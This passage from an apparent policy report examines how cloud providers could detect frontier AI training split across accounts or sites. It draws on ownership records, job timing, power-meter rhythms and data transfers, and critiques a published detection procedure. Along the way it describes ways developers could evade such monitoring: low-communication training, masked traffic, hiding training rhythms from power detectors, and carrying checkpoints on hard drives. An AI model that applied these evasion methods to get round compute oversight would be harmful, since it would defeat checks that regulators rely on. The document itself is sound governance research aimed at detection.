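A list of directors can also omit the person who runs a company. Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, left her posts as director and managing director in November 2023. But Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, reporting on a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments, describes her as chief executive in June 2025. Both could be true, because a chief executive doesn't have to be a director. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient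 evidence of offences* (2026) reports that Singapore police warned her for giving inaccurate information that downplayed her role, but found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses over the declarations for server purchases.

Malaysian records show a financial relationship with Alibaba that doesn't appear in the shareholdings. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex, the Alibaba company mentioned above, as security in case it failed to meet certain obligations. The Straits Times found that the arrangement was still active in November 2026. However, a company with a claim on equipment doesn't necessarily decide how anyone uses it.

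Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, suggested in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Megaspeed's liabilities rose to almost $3 billion in 2024, about as much as its assets, so the money for its growth came almost entirely from creditors. This is consistent with Culper's account, but the money could equally have come from other lenders or suppliers. The Financial Times separately reported that Alibaba was a major customer. Neither Alibaba nor Megaspeed answered The Straits Times' questions about their relationship. Even if Culper is right, a majority-ownership test would not place Megaspeed in Alibaba's group, and a control test would depend on unpublished contracts.

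It is also unresolved whether Megaspeed broke the law. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but neither department has disclosed any charges. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarizes a New York Times investigation, which alleged that Megaspeed either made its chips available to Chinese companies or shipped them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, and Nvidia's chief executive later said the company had checked for illegal shipments.

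The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s but appeared able to rent time on them abroad. Proof that Alibaba was a customer would therefore not show that any chips had reached China. Singapore's police are investigating where the servers went after Malaysia, which ownership records cannot show. The police have asked for records from the United States and other countries, and the home affairs ministry says the US server supplier Supermicro gave only limited cooperation.

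In another Singapore case, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over purchases of servers. MustShareNews' *2 Singaporeans charged in raid over Nvidia chips fraud linked to China* reports that one of them allegedly claimed a company called Luxuriate Your Life would use the servers. The other two are charged over a promise that the goods would go only to authorized users. If the allegations are true, the supplier needed to check the buyer's ownership and also get independent evidence of who would use the servers.

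### One owner, one model or two

An investigator has to check who owned a company on the date of each computing job, because ownership can change between the first job and the last. Megaspeed changed owners twice in 2023, about eight months apart, and the slowest split in the earlier illustration takes 400 days. Someone who looked up only the current shareholders could attribute the first job to the wrong group.

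Even a complete and correctly dated chain shows only that Cedar and Dogwood are under common control. They may be training one model together or two separate ones, and the investigator needs records of the jobs themselves to find out which.

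## Comparing when jobs start, stop and synchronize

The timing of Cedar's and Dogwood's jobs can help show whether they are part of the same run. Billing records show when a customer's machines started and stopped, and a provider can often measure power use and network traffic too. Timing can also link jobs with unrelated owners, such as the members of a university consortium.

### Similar start dates

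The copies in a parallel split often start together because they begin from the same parameters and soon need to exchange updates. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026), which simulates power use at several sites, gives all parts of a split job the same start time. Some training software lets copies join later, so jobs with different start dates may still belong to the same training run.

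Matching start times are weak evidence that two jobs belong to the same run, because many unrelated jobs also start at about the same time. Suppose 1,000 large jobs start at random moments over 90 days, or 2,160 hours. They make 499,500 pairs, and the chance that the two jobs in a pair start within an hour of each other is about 2/2,160, or 1 in 1,080. About 460 pairs would match by chance. If ten pairs did belong to common runs, and the jobs in each pair started together, those pairs would make up only about 2% of the matches.

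Actual start times are less random than this. Engineers tend to start jobs during working hours, and many customers start soon after a price cut or the arrival of a new chip. Reservations can also have fixed start times. AWS sells Capacity Blocks, which reserve AI chips for a limited period. When they launched in 2023, every block started at 11:30 UTC. Jobs already queued on AWS can launch automatically when the reserved period begins. AWS has since relaxed the schedule, and *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024) announced almost immediate starts.

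| When the 1,000 unrelated jobs start | Pairs within an hour of each other |
|---|---|
| At any moment in the 90 days | about 460 |
| During the same eight working hours, Monday to Friday | about 1,800 |
| On a random day, but always at the same time of day | about 5,550 |

### One job beginning as another ends

In a sequential split, the new job may start within an hour of the old one ending if the developer has booked the next machines in advance. If the developer has to wait for chips, the gap may be days, and the timing then doesn't help link the two jobs.

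Chance produces many apparent handovers. If jobs in the example end as often as they start, an average of 0.46 unrelated jobs will start in the hour after each one ends, which again makes about 460 matches across the 1,000 jobs. Chance alone would also produce about 100 chains of four jobs linked by three handovers (1,000 × 0.46³). The provider can narrow the search by requiring each job to use about as many chips as the one before. If one job in ten meets that condition, the expected number of accidental four-job chains falls to about 0.1.

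Even a close match in size and time can have an innocent explanation. When a cluster is full, a new customer can start only after another has stopped. AWS ends all Capacity Blocks at 11:30 UTC, so under the original schedule one customer's block could begin when another's ended. AWS also lets organizations share a block among several accounts to keep the chips in continuous use (AWS, 2026). Two accounts that use a block one after the other probably have the same owner, but they may be training different models.

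### Repeated coincidences and common causes

Several coincidences between the same two jobs are much stronger evidence than one. If start and end times were independent and random, the chance that an unrelated pair matched on both would be less than one in a million, so we would expect 0.4 such matches among the 499,500 pairs.

But many jobs have standard lengths. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, customers can reserve a block for one to 14 days or for a multiple of seven days, up to 182 days. That gives 38 possible lengths. If all 1,000 jobs were spread evenly across these lengths, about 12 of the 460 pairs that started together would also end together. Some lengths are probably more popular than others, which would produce more matches.

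The scoring method for account records can allow for this. A matching end time would add about 10 bits if end times were random, but it adds only about 5 bits when the two jobs started together and there are 38 equally common job lengths. In general, u (the chance of a match between unrelated jobs) should be estimated from jobs exposed to the same common cause. If a power cut stops every job at a site, a matching end time adds no bits, because unrelated jobs there were certain to stop together too.

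AWS limits a customer to 256 ordinary machines across all of the customer's Capacity Blocks, or 2,048 GPUs at eight per machine. The 7,200-chip jobs in the earlier illustration would therefore need a different kind of contract. Such contracts can also have standard dates, such as a start on the first of the month.

### Shared interruptions and restarts

Large jobs stop often enough that linked jobs could stop together many times. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job with 7,200 chips in 900 servers would stop about twice a day, or about 200 times in 100 days. Two unrelated jobs of this size would stop within five minutes of each other by chance about three times in those 100 days.

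When copies synchronize at every step, none can begin the next step until all have exchanged their updates, so a failure at one site stops the others. If four 7,200-chip jobs trained one model this way, each provider would see about eight stops a day, two from failures at its own site and six from failures elsewhere. Over 100 days, the four jobs would stop together about 800 times.

Newer software weakens this signal for reasons unrelated to concealment. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. When every copy has to restart, recovery takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Meta's new system restarts only the copy that failed and reduces the stall to about three minutes, which leaves 80% of the time for training. All the sites still stall briefly, but only one fully restarts.

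Maintenance can stop unrelated jobs at the same time. It caused 6.2% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. If maintenance always stopped two unrelated jobs at one provider together, they would share about 13 such stops in 100 days. The provider can exclude these by checking its maintenance records. Power failures, network faults and schedules that follow cheap electricity also stop unrelated jobs together, sometimes at more than one provider.

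### A shared rhythm of training steps

In each training step, the chips use a lot of power to calculate, then less while they exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may drop 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives typical step times of one to ten seconds, though Salpekar and colleagues report about 20 seconds for Meta's largest runs.

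If copies synchronize at every step, they can all go only as fast as the slowest one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, note that overheating chips and congested network links can slow a run for tens of seconds to hours. In a split run, such a slowdown at one site would appear at every other site too. Shared slowdowns are better evidence that jobs are linked than a similar average step time, because unrelated developers who train similar models on the same type of chip may have nearly equal step times.

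Weather can cause some of the same shared changes in unrelated jobs. Temperature alters training speed by 1–2% over a day, and nearby sites have hot afternoons at the same time. Unrelated jobs at one site may also change together if they share a power limit. Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, modeled a site that slows its chips when total demand is too high. The limit normally spreads out the jobs' power peaks, but a control system that reacts too slowly can synchronize them. The study used theory and simulations, with no data from a real facility.

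In other cases the rhythm may not be visible from outside. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the US utility Southern Company limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz (cycles per second). By the estimates in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion*, the main swing from 100,000 H100 chips would be about 25 megawatts, so a site of that size would have to smooth its power use to comply. The same estimates give about 1.8 megawatts for 7,200 chips, which is well within the limit.

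### Detecting training with a power meter

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a power meter could reveal training at a data center whose operator claimed to be running only finished models for users. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated five-minute power traces. They adapted their simulation of the training jobs from a model in Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). One set of traces contained a large training run that accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. The other set replaced that run with a finished model answering requests. Both sets had smaller training jobs in the background.

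A run with one step per second produces a line at 1 Hz in the power spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. The line wanders as the steps speed up and slow down. To follow it, the software divides a trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how far each narrow frequency band stands out from the others in the same frame. It then looks for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

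score = (total strength along the path − number of bands the path moves) ÷ number of frames

A steady or slowly wandering line scores highly, while the irregular power use of a model answering requests does not. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the traces without the large run exceeded it. At that threshold, the software detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of steady rhythms but only 23% of those that wandered by 0.4 Hz.

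The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that sharply filters out fast variation would need about 3.4 readings per second.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a site with no large run would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute traces. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. This test still detected 87% of runs that used the most effective concealment method they tried. In a small training experiment, that method required 93% more compute, but the extra compute needed for a large model is unknown.

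These figures depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data center. The search covers steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, which excludes the 20-second rhythm of Meta's largest runs. Other regular work can trigger the alarm, including large batches of requests to a finished model.

The method detects training at one site and does not link two sites. Alarms at both sites would suggest that both were training, but not that they were training the same model. Kimpson and colleagues also note that when a site has several training runs, the detector cannot identify which run produced a line.

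### Comparing power use at several sites

No published test appears to have compared rhythms at two sites to find out whether they were training one model. The closest work concerns the stability of the electricity grid, which can suffer when several data centers raise and lower their power use together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, simulated a grid with three data centers and calculated how much of the variation in their power use followed one common pattern. If every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, then:

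index = (1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3

The index is 0.33 when the three sites vary independently and 1 when they move together perfectly. In the simulation, it was typically 0.52 even in periods that the researchers classed as normal, which by the formula is a correlation of about 0.28. They attribute this to a shared cooling cycle, which is unrelated to synchronized training.

The method detected 52% of the 102 time windows in which power use was synchronized and gave false alarms in 20.8% of the other 668, so about 53 alarms were correct and 139 were false. The researchers defined synchronized windows by how strongly the power readings were correlated, so their results do not show how often sites with correlated power share a training job.

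The same group's *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (2026) tested whether a small program could tell more accurately with more data if three simulated sites were varying independently. Its accuracy was 67% with 3.2 seconds of data, the same as always choosing the more common answer, and 77% with a minute. The researchers' fitted formula implies almost perfect accuracy with a few minutes of data, if it holds beyond the one minute they tested. However, more data only reduces errors due to chance, so two sites with the same cooling cycle will still be correlated after a month. The researchers have not confirmed the method on a real event involving several data centers.

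### A shared interval between synchronizations

Some training methods let each copy work alone for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. Between exchanges, the copies run at their own pace, and a brief stall at one site need not affect the rest. The only timing they share is the interval between synchronizations, which is much longer than a step. For example, Kryś and colleagues report that INTELLECT-1 synchronized once every 38 minutes. A provider can look for such an interval in records with one reading per minute, even though these are far too coarse to show individual steps. Seferis and Fist published a detection procedure that includes a search for these intervals.

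Two jobs with the same interval may still be unrelated, because routine checkpoints also produce regular pauses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, suggests saving a checkpoint every 50 to 100 steps, or about every 5 to 10 minutes. Developers who use the same default settings may therefore have the same interval. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that all the GPUs in a job may wait together for a checkpoint to finish, so this pause can look like a synchronization in a power trace.

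Pauses that also happen at the same moments are more informative. Two unrelated jobs that both pause every 38 minutes have about a 1 in 19 chance of pausing within a minute of each other. If they do, and their intervals are exactly equal, they will stay aligned, so thousands of later matches will add no evidence. But if the intervals differ by one second, the jobs will drift a minute apart after 60 pauses, or 38 hours.

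The interval between exchanges is usually a set number of training steps, so it lengthens when training slows down. Jobs that stay aligned for weeks, through slowdowns and restarts, are therefore very likely to belong to the same run. Irregular moments are the most useful evidence, such as when a fault delays one site's exchange by seven minutes and the other site's exchange is also seven minutes late. However, unrelated jobs can also stay aligned if both follow the clock, for instance by saving a checkpoint every hour on the hour, because they return to the same schedule after any delay.

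How much the sites have in common depends on whether the copies wait for one another:

| How the copies synchronize | What the sites share |
|---|---|
| After every step | The pace of the steps, slowdowns and stalls |
| After many steps, waiting for every copy | The interval, and delays to an exchange |
| After many steps, without waiting | Possibly an interval, but no stalls |

In the last arrangement, used in Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a central program collects updates from the copies that are ready, while the others keep training and catch up later. The system also sends different parts of the model at different times, in the background, so an exchange need not interrupt the calculations. Google DeepMind designed the system to keep hardware failures from spreading, but it also removes most of the timing evidence that could connect the sites. The copies still have to send their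 updates to the central program, so the network traffic remains.

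## Following gradients and checkpoints between sites

Separate jobs can train one model only if updates or a checkpoint pass between them, and there is no reason to send either between unrelated jobs. Data movement is therefore the most direct evidence a provider can get, without looking inside the jobs, that they belong to the same run.

### How much data has to move

In each training step, every copy of the model calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and strength of the change each parameter needs. In conventional parallel training, the copies average their gradients and all make the same change. An update has one number per parameter, so for the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier illustration, at 2 bytes per number, one update is 800 GB.

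If a step takes 10 seconds, each site has to send 640 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) for all 100 days. If the sites exchange updates once every 500 steps, the average falls to about 1.3 Gbit/s. Each site also has to receive the combined update, which is usually about the same size as the one it sends.

A checkpoint is larger than an update because the next job needs the optimizer state as well as the parameters. For each parameter, the optimizer state typically consists of a more precise copy and two running averages based on recent gradients. With 2 bytes for the parameter and 4 bytes for each of the other three numbers, a checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 5.6 terabytes (TB) for this model.

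| What one site sends | Size of each transfer | How often | Average rate | Total in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update after every step | 800 GB | Every 10 seconds | 640 Gbit/s | about 690,000 TB |
| Update after every 500 steps | 800 GB | Every 83 minutes | 1.3 Gbit/s | about 1,400 TB (1.4 petabytes) |
| Checkpoint at a handover | 5.6 TB | Once | | 5.6 TB |

A 10 Gbit/s connection could carry the checkpoint in about 75 minutes. A provider looking for a sequential split therefore has to find one short transfer in months of records.

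The exact volume depends on how the sites exchange updates. In one common arrangement, they form a ring and pass pieces of the update to their neighbors. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, *n* sites then need 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the bandwidth, so each of four sites would send 1.2 TB per exchange instead of 800 GB.

Answering users' requests needs far less traffic than conventional training. A million tokens per second, at 4 bytes each, is only 32 megabits per second of text, although web formatting can multiply that. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent large training runs, by giving a group of, for example, 128 chips fast connections to one another but an external connection that is fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. A site that sends hundreds of gigabits per second for weeks is clearly doing more than answering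 users' requests, but this is much harder to tell at 1.3 gigabits per second.

### Training with less communication

Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo in 2023 as a way to train over slower connections. Each copy trains alone for *H* steps, and its site then calculates how far the parameters have moved:

change = parameters at the last exchange − parameters now

The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared model, and continue from the result. Because they exchange data once every *H* steps instead of after every step, total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. Each exchange is still as large as before, so the method alone doesn't reduce peak traffic.

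A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, reduces the peak by dividing the model into fragments and sending them at different times. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, kept this approach. In its experiments, each copy sent one of 24 fragments at every step, so each fragment was sent once every 24 steps. The fragments were nearly equal in size, which kept traffic fairly steady instead of concentrating it in occasional large bursts.

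In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, rounding the transmitted numbers from 16 bits each to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32%. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers with one-second steps, conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit numbers.

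The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four US regions. Douillard reports that connections of 2–5 Gbit/s were enough and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived because a company planning a large run with the conventional method would reserve extra bandwidth, which the team had not done.

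*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers trained the largest model among these examples, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. A blockchain was used to coordinate and reward them. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and up to 20 contributed to any one update.

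The participants trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The software sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096 and saved the rest to add to later updates. Each number sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. A block therefore needed 896 bits instead of 131,072 at 32 bits per number, which made the update about 146 times smaller.

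By this calculation, each participant sent about 2 GB per exchange. Lidin and colleagues report maximum speeds of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. The upload alone would take more than two minutes at 110 megabits per second, so their figures for speed and exchange time seem inconsistent.

| System | Largest model trained | Sites | Reduction in communication |
|---|---|---|---|
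| Early DiLoCo experiments | about 1 billion parameters | 4 servers | about 500 times |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 | about 400 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 at once | about 4,400 times |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | 8 groups of chips in 4 regions | about 240 times (simulation with 5 billion parameters) |

The figures for the early experiments come from Seferis and Fist. The reductions for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are relative to sending 32-bit numbers at every step, and they reflect both less frequent exchanges and smaller updates. They cover only the data each participant sent. In Covenant-72B, each participant also had to download everyone else's updates, so its incoming traffic fell by much less.

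All of these runs were much smaller than the one in the illustration. By the parameter-based formula, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/200 of 10^26. It performed about as well on standard tests as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. Seferis and Fist considered it unknown whether such methods would work for the largest models. The newer results make it more plausible that they would, but do not settle the question. Google showed with Gemini 2.5 that conventional synchronization works between data centers at large scale, but this requires a network that a provider can hardly overlook.

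### A weaker traffic signal

Suppose the four jobs in the illustration used Covenant-72B's compression and exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each update would be about 11 GB, and each site would send an average of 0.3 Gbit/s, less than 1/2,000 of the conventional rate. A provider looking for unusually fast connections would miss this traffic. But over 100 days each site would send about 315 TB, more than 50 times the size of a checkpoint. The provider could still notice the traffic by adding up the data each customer exchanges with each destination over several weeks.

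Decoupled DiLoCo's steady traffic is harder to recognize than bursts. Kryś and colleagues also expect that developers could deliberately mask communication patterns. Regular exchanges are therefore useful evidence that jobs are linked, but their absence doesn't show that a job is running alone.

The newer systems also change which addresses communicate with each other. Decoupled DiLoCo sends updates through a central program, so the copies normally don't connect to each other directly. In Covenant-72B, participants uploaded their updates to storage at the internet company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded them. A provider hosting one participant would have seen no connection to any other participant. It would have seen only traffic to and from Cloudflare, which many unrelated customers also use.

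Some direct connections between training sites may remain. When a site joins a Decoupled DiLoCo run late or returns after a long failure, it copies the current parameters and optimizer state from another training site. According to the paper, this transfer contains three numbers per parameter, which for the 400-billion-parameter model is 1.2 trillion numbers, or 2.4 TB at 2 bytes each. Occasional transfers of this size between two sites can reveal a connection that is hidden in the routine traffic.

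In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rahman (2026) argues that distributed training could weaken rules that rely on detecting large clusters. Rahman recommends additional safeguards such as chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Customers normally encrypt data before sending it to another site, but the provider can still record the addresses at both ends of the connection, the number of bytes sent, and when the transfer started and stopped. Encryption hardly changes the size of a large file, so a 5.6 TB checkpoint appears as a transfer of about 5.6 TB.

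The provider cannot see whether the file is a checkpoint, a collection of videos, a company's archives or something else. Even if the provider correctly guesses that the file contains a model's parameters, it cannot tell which model from the size. An 800 GB transfer could hold 400 billion parameters at 2 bytes each or 800 billion at 1 byte each.

Providers already collect much of this information. Seferis and Fist list the volume of data entering and leaving a cluster among the measurements providers take to monitor their equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 monitoring and enforcement methods, rates the use of such records as possible today. Many providers also charge for outgoing data, so they may still have the monthly total in billing records after deleting the detailed network logs.

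If data goes to an address owned by another cloud provider, the sending provider knows which company received it but usually not which of that company's customers did. Private lines can hide even more, because the provider may be able to measure how much data enters a customer's own line without knowing where it goes next. Kryś and colleagues note that large cloud companies could connect distant data centers through unused optical fiber.

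### Seeing one end or both

When both jobs run at one provider, that provider can see both ends of a transfer. For example, its records might show that one account sent 5.6 TB to another and that the second account's chips started work soon afterwards. The provider hasn't seen a checkpoint, but it knows who sent and received the data and what both customers' machines were doing at the time.

The two accounts may not need to send anything over a long-distance network. If the first account gives the second permission to read its storage, the new job can load the checkpoint directly. The storage logs record one account reading another's files, which is stronger evidence than two addresses in a traffic record. Providers looking for sequential splits should therefore check shared storage as well as network traffic.

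When the jobs run at different providers, each provider sees only its own end of a transfer, so one can see that 5.6 TB left a customer's machines and the other that 5.6 TB arrived. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and IP addresses might reveal a parallel split, but that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. Ansari similarly says that the main weakness of this kind of monitoring is the lack of combined records from several providers.

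If two providers did compare records, they would still find some accidental matches. Suppose 1,000 customers at one provider each send one large transfer a day and 1,000 customers at another each receive one, making a million possible pairs. The transfers start at random times and range from 1 to 100 TB, with sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About one unrelated pair in 230 will then match in size to within 1%, and one in 144 will start within five minutes of each other, so about 30 pairs a day should match on both by chance.

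If the same pair must match again the next day, the expected number of accidental matches falls to about 0.001. A parallel split with an exchange every 83 minutes would give more than 1,700 chances to check, while a sequential handover gives only one. A single matching transfer is a reason to investigate, but a long series of matches is strong evidence that two customers are exchanging data.

Shared schedules make accidental matches more common, as they do for job start times. For example, many companies run backups at midnight. Standard file sizes have the same effect. Two unrelated customers who download the same publicly available model receive the same number of bytes, and they may both start training soon afterwards.

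### Backups, datasets and other look-alikes

Large transfers between data centers are routine, and several kinds can resemble the movement of updates or checkpoints.

| Ordinary activity | What it resembles | How it usually differs |
|---|---|---|
| Backing up checkpoints at another site | A sequential handover | It repeats on a schedule, and no training job starts at the destination |
| Copying a dataset | A sequential handover | It can be much larger than a checkpoint, and both sites may keep using their copies |
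| Sending a finished model to sites that answer requests | A sequential handover | One site sends to many, without the optimizer state |
| Keeping two databases alike | A parallel exchange | It continues when the training jobs stop |

Data volume is a poor way to separate these cases. A company that backs up the 5.6 TB checkpoint once a day sends an average of 0.5 Gbit/s, more than the 0.3 Gbit/s in the compressed parallel split. A detector that ranked customers only by volume would place the harmless backup above the split training job. Any fixed limit on data exchange has the same problem, including the threshold in Seferis and Fist's detection procedure.

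Datasets can be even larger than checkpoints. The 42 trillion tokens in the illustration take up about 170 TB at 4 bytes each, 30 times the size of a checkpoint, and images and video can take up far more. A developer may copy the whole dataset to a new site before a job begins or copy it gradually while the job runs. If the provider sees only incoming data, gradual copying can look much like one side of a parallel exchange.

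Traffic direction helps distinguish a parallel split from backups and dataset transfers, which move mainly one way. Sites in a parallel split both send and receive, though not necessarily in equal amounts. A Covenant-72B participant could download as many as 19 updates for each one it uploaded, so a rule that required balanced traffic would miss it.

Comparing the traffic with the jobs' activity also helps show what the traffic is for. If two sites stop exchanging data whenever training pauses and resume when it restarts, the traffic probably belongs to the training, since database traffic would normally continue during a pause. If a large file arrives and the receiving chips stay idle for a month, the file is more likely to be a backup than a handover of the training job.

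A backup can also become a handover. If the original site loses power, the developer may restart training at the site that holds the backup, and the two jobs then form a sequential split. The checkpoint is already there, so no new transfer is needed, and a provider that examined only the traffic just before the second job started would miss the connection.

Kryś and colleagues note that post-training, the further training that improves a model after the main run, works well across separate sites. In reinforcement learning, for example, one site can send the latest parameters to others, which use them to generate answers and send the text back. Much more data flows out than returns, so the traffic resembles that of a company distributing a finished model, even though the sites are helping to train the same one.

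### Moving data without a network

Monitoring a data center's external connections will not detect data that people carry in on hard drives. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives contained data for training an AI model, and the engineers' Chinese employer had rented servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center.

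The report was about training data and did not describe a training run split between sites. But a developer could move a checkpoint the same way, and any method that relies on network traffic to find sequential splits could miss the transfer. This is much less of a problem for parallel splits, because they need frequent exchanges.

The data center may have other records of a delivery like this. Someone has to bring the drives into the building and connect them, and the customer's storage fills up without matching incoming traffic. Such deliveries are not suspicious in themselves, because cloud companies have long offered to load data from physical drives for customers whose internet connections are too slow.

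## Combining the signals into a detection procedure

A shared payment card, a matching start time and a large transfer can each have an innocent explanation, so a provider needs a rule for deciding when the evidence justifies an inspection. Seferis and Fist published one in 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference. Their procedure sorts jobs by whether they could be training, adds up each customer's jobs, and compares the totals with fixed thresholds. It uses customer identity, timing and data exchange, but not power rhythms or shared interruptions.

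The paper argues that the procedure would work but does not test it on real or simulated records, so it gives no rates of false or missed links. Several of its claims can be checked with arithmetic alone.

### Five assumptions

| | Assumption | Why the procedure needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Fewer than ten providers can train the most advanced models | Only a few companies have to report |
| A2 | Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, traffic and power use without seeing code or data | They can estimate compute and data exchange |
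| A3 | Providers can identify their customers | They can group jobs by customer |
| A4 | Providers may report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body | Someone can add up jobs at different providers |
| A5 | Developers want to finish training within about 18 months | A long enough delay counts as success |

A2 is well supported. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024 and found that providers often already collect this kind of data to improve their services. A3 is less well supported, because a verified name on one account does not show which other accounts the same owner controls. Kryś and colleagues think work on KYC and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly. Seferis and Fist say A4 is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political.

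In A5, Seferis and Fist aim to make undetected training slow, not impossible. They call the result "effectively safe" if a developer can avoid detection only by stretching a run to three years or more, because by then other developers will have moved ahead and regulators will have had time to respond.

### Sorting jobs into three groups

The first algorithm examines one job at a time. If the customer declares that the job is training, the algorithm labels it "training". Otherwise it compares the job's total FLOP, its FLOP per second and the bandwidth between its servers with the thresholds C, R and B, respectively. It labels the job "training" if all three thresholds are reached, "potentially training" if one or two are, and "non-training" if none are.

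Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24 FLOP here if the legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP, so that the algorithm keeps small jobs that may be parts of a larger run. They would not lower R or B, because they say these quantities do not add up across jobs. This is true of speed when jobs run in sequence, but the speeds of parallel jobs add up.

The argument for this sorting is that a customer can disguise training only by adding other activity, which cannot reduce the compute that training needs. This argument is good for total compute but weaker for bandwidth, which newer training methods can reduce.

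The labels are very cautious. A company that uses thousands of chips to answer users' questions could reach all three thresholds, and the algorithm would label its work "training". Even a small job may reach B, because modern AI servers come with fast connections. Seferis and Fist accept such errors because they consider an unnecessary inspection much less harmful than a missed training run.

### Adding up one customer's jobs

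The second algorithm takes one customer's jobs and considers every period between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest. For each period it does three things:

1. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran one after another.
2. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, called D.
3. It combines sequential and parallel jobs that exchanged more than D and adds up their compute.

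The algorithm marks the customer "to-be-inspected" if any total reaches C, which is now the full legal threshold, or if any total divided by the jobs' duration reaches R. Otherwise it marks the customer "benign".

The first step requires no evidence that a checkpoint passed between the jobs, so it also combines jobs that trained separate models in succession for one company. This avoids missing links when a company moves a checkpoint on a hard drive, but it can also create many false links.

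A provider would have to correct a few details in the published version before using it. The second algorithm collects only jobs labeled "potentially training", so a literal implementation would leave out those labeled "training", although the explanation suggests that both belong. It also starts from jobs that are running or booked, but in a sequential split the earlier jobs have already finished, so the provider would need to keep their records too.

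### What the thresholds mean in practice

Seferis and Fist would set R so low that a run below it takes three to four years to reach the frontier, meaning the level of the most advanced models. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a time of 3.5 years, or about 110 million seconds:

R = 10^26 ÷ (1.1 × 10^8) ≈ 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second

This is the combined peak speed of roughly 900 H100s. With a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, R would be a tenth of that, or about 90 H100s, which fill 11 or 12 of the usual eight-chip servers.

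To set D, they would multiply the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates and then reduce the result by a "few orders of magnitude". In the earlier illustration, exchanging full updates at every step for 100 days takes about 690 petabytes. Reducing this a thousandfold gives a D of about 0.7 petabytes.

They give no number for B, but say it should match the speed of the best current connections between GPUs.

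### The four shares

Suppose one customer runs the four parallel jobs from the illustration, each using about 7,200 H100s and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Each job's compute is 25 times the first algorithm's C, and its chips' combined peak speed is about eight times R. If the servers also have fast connections, the label is "training".

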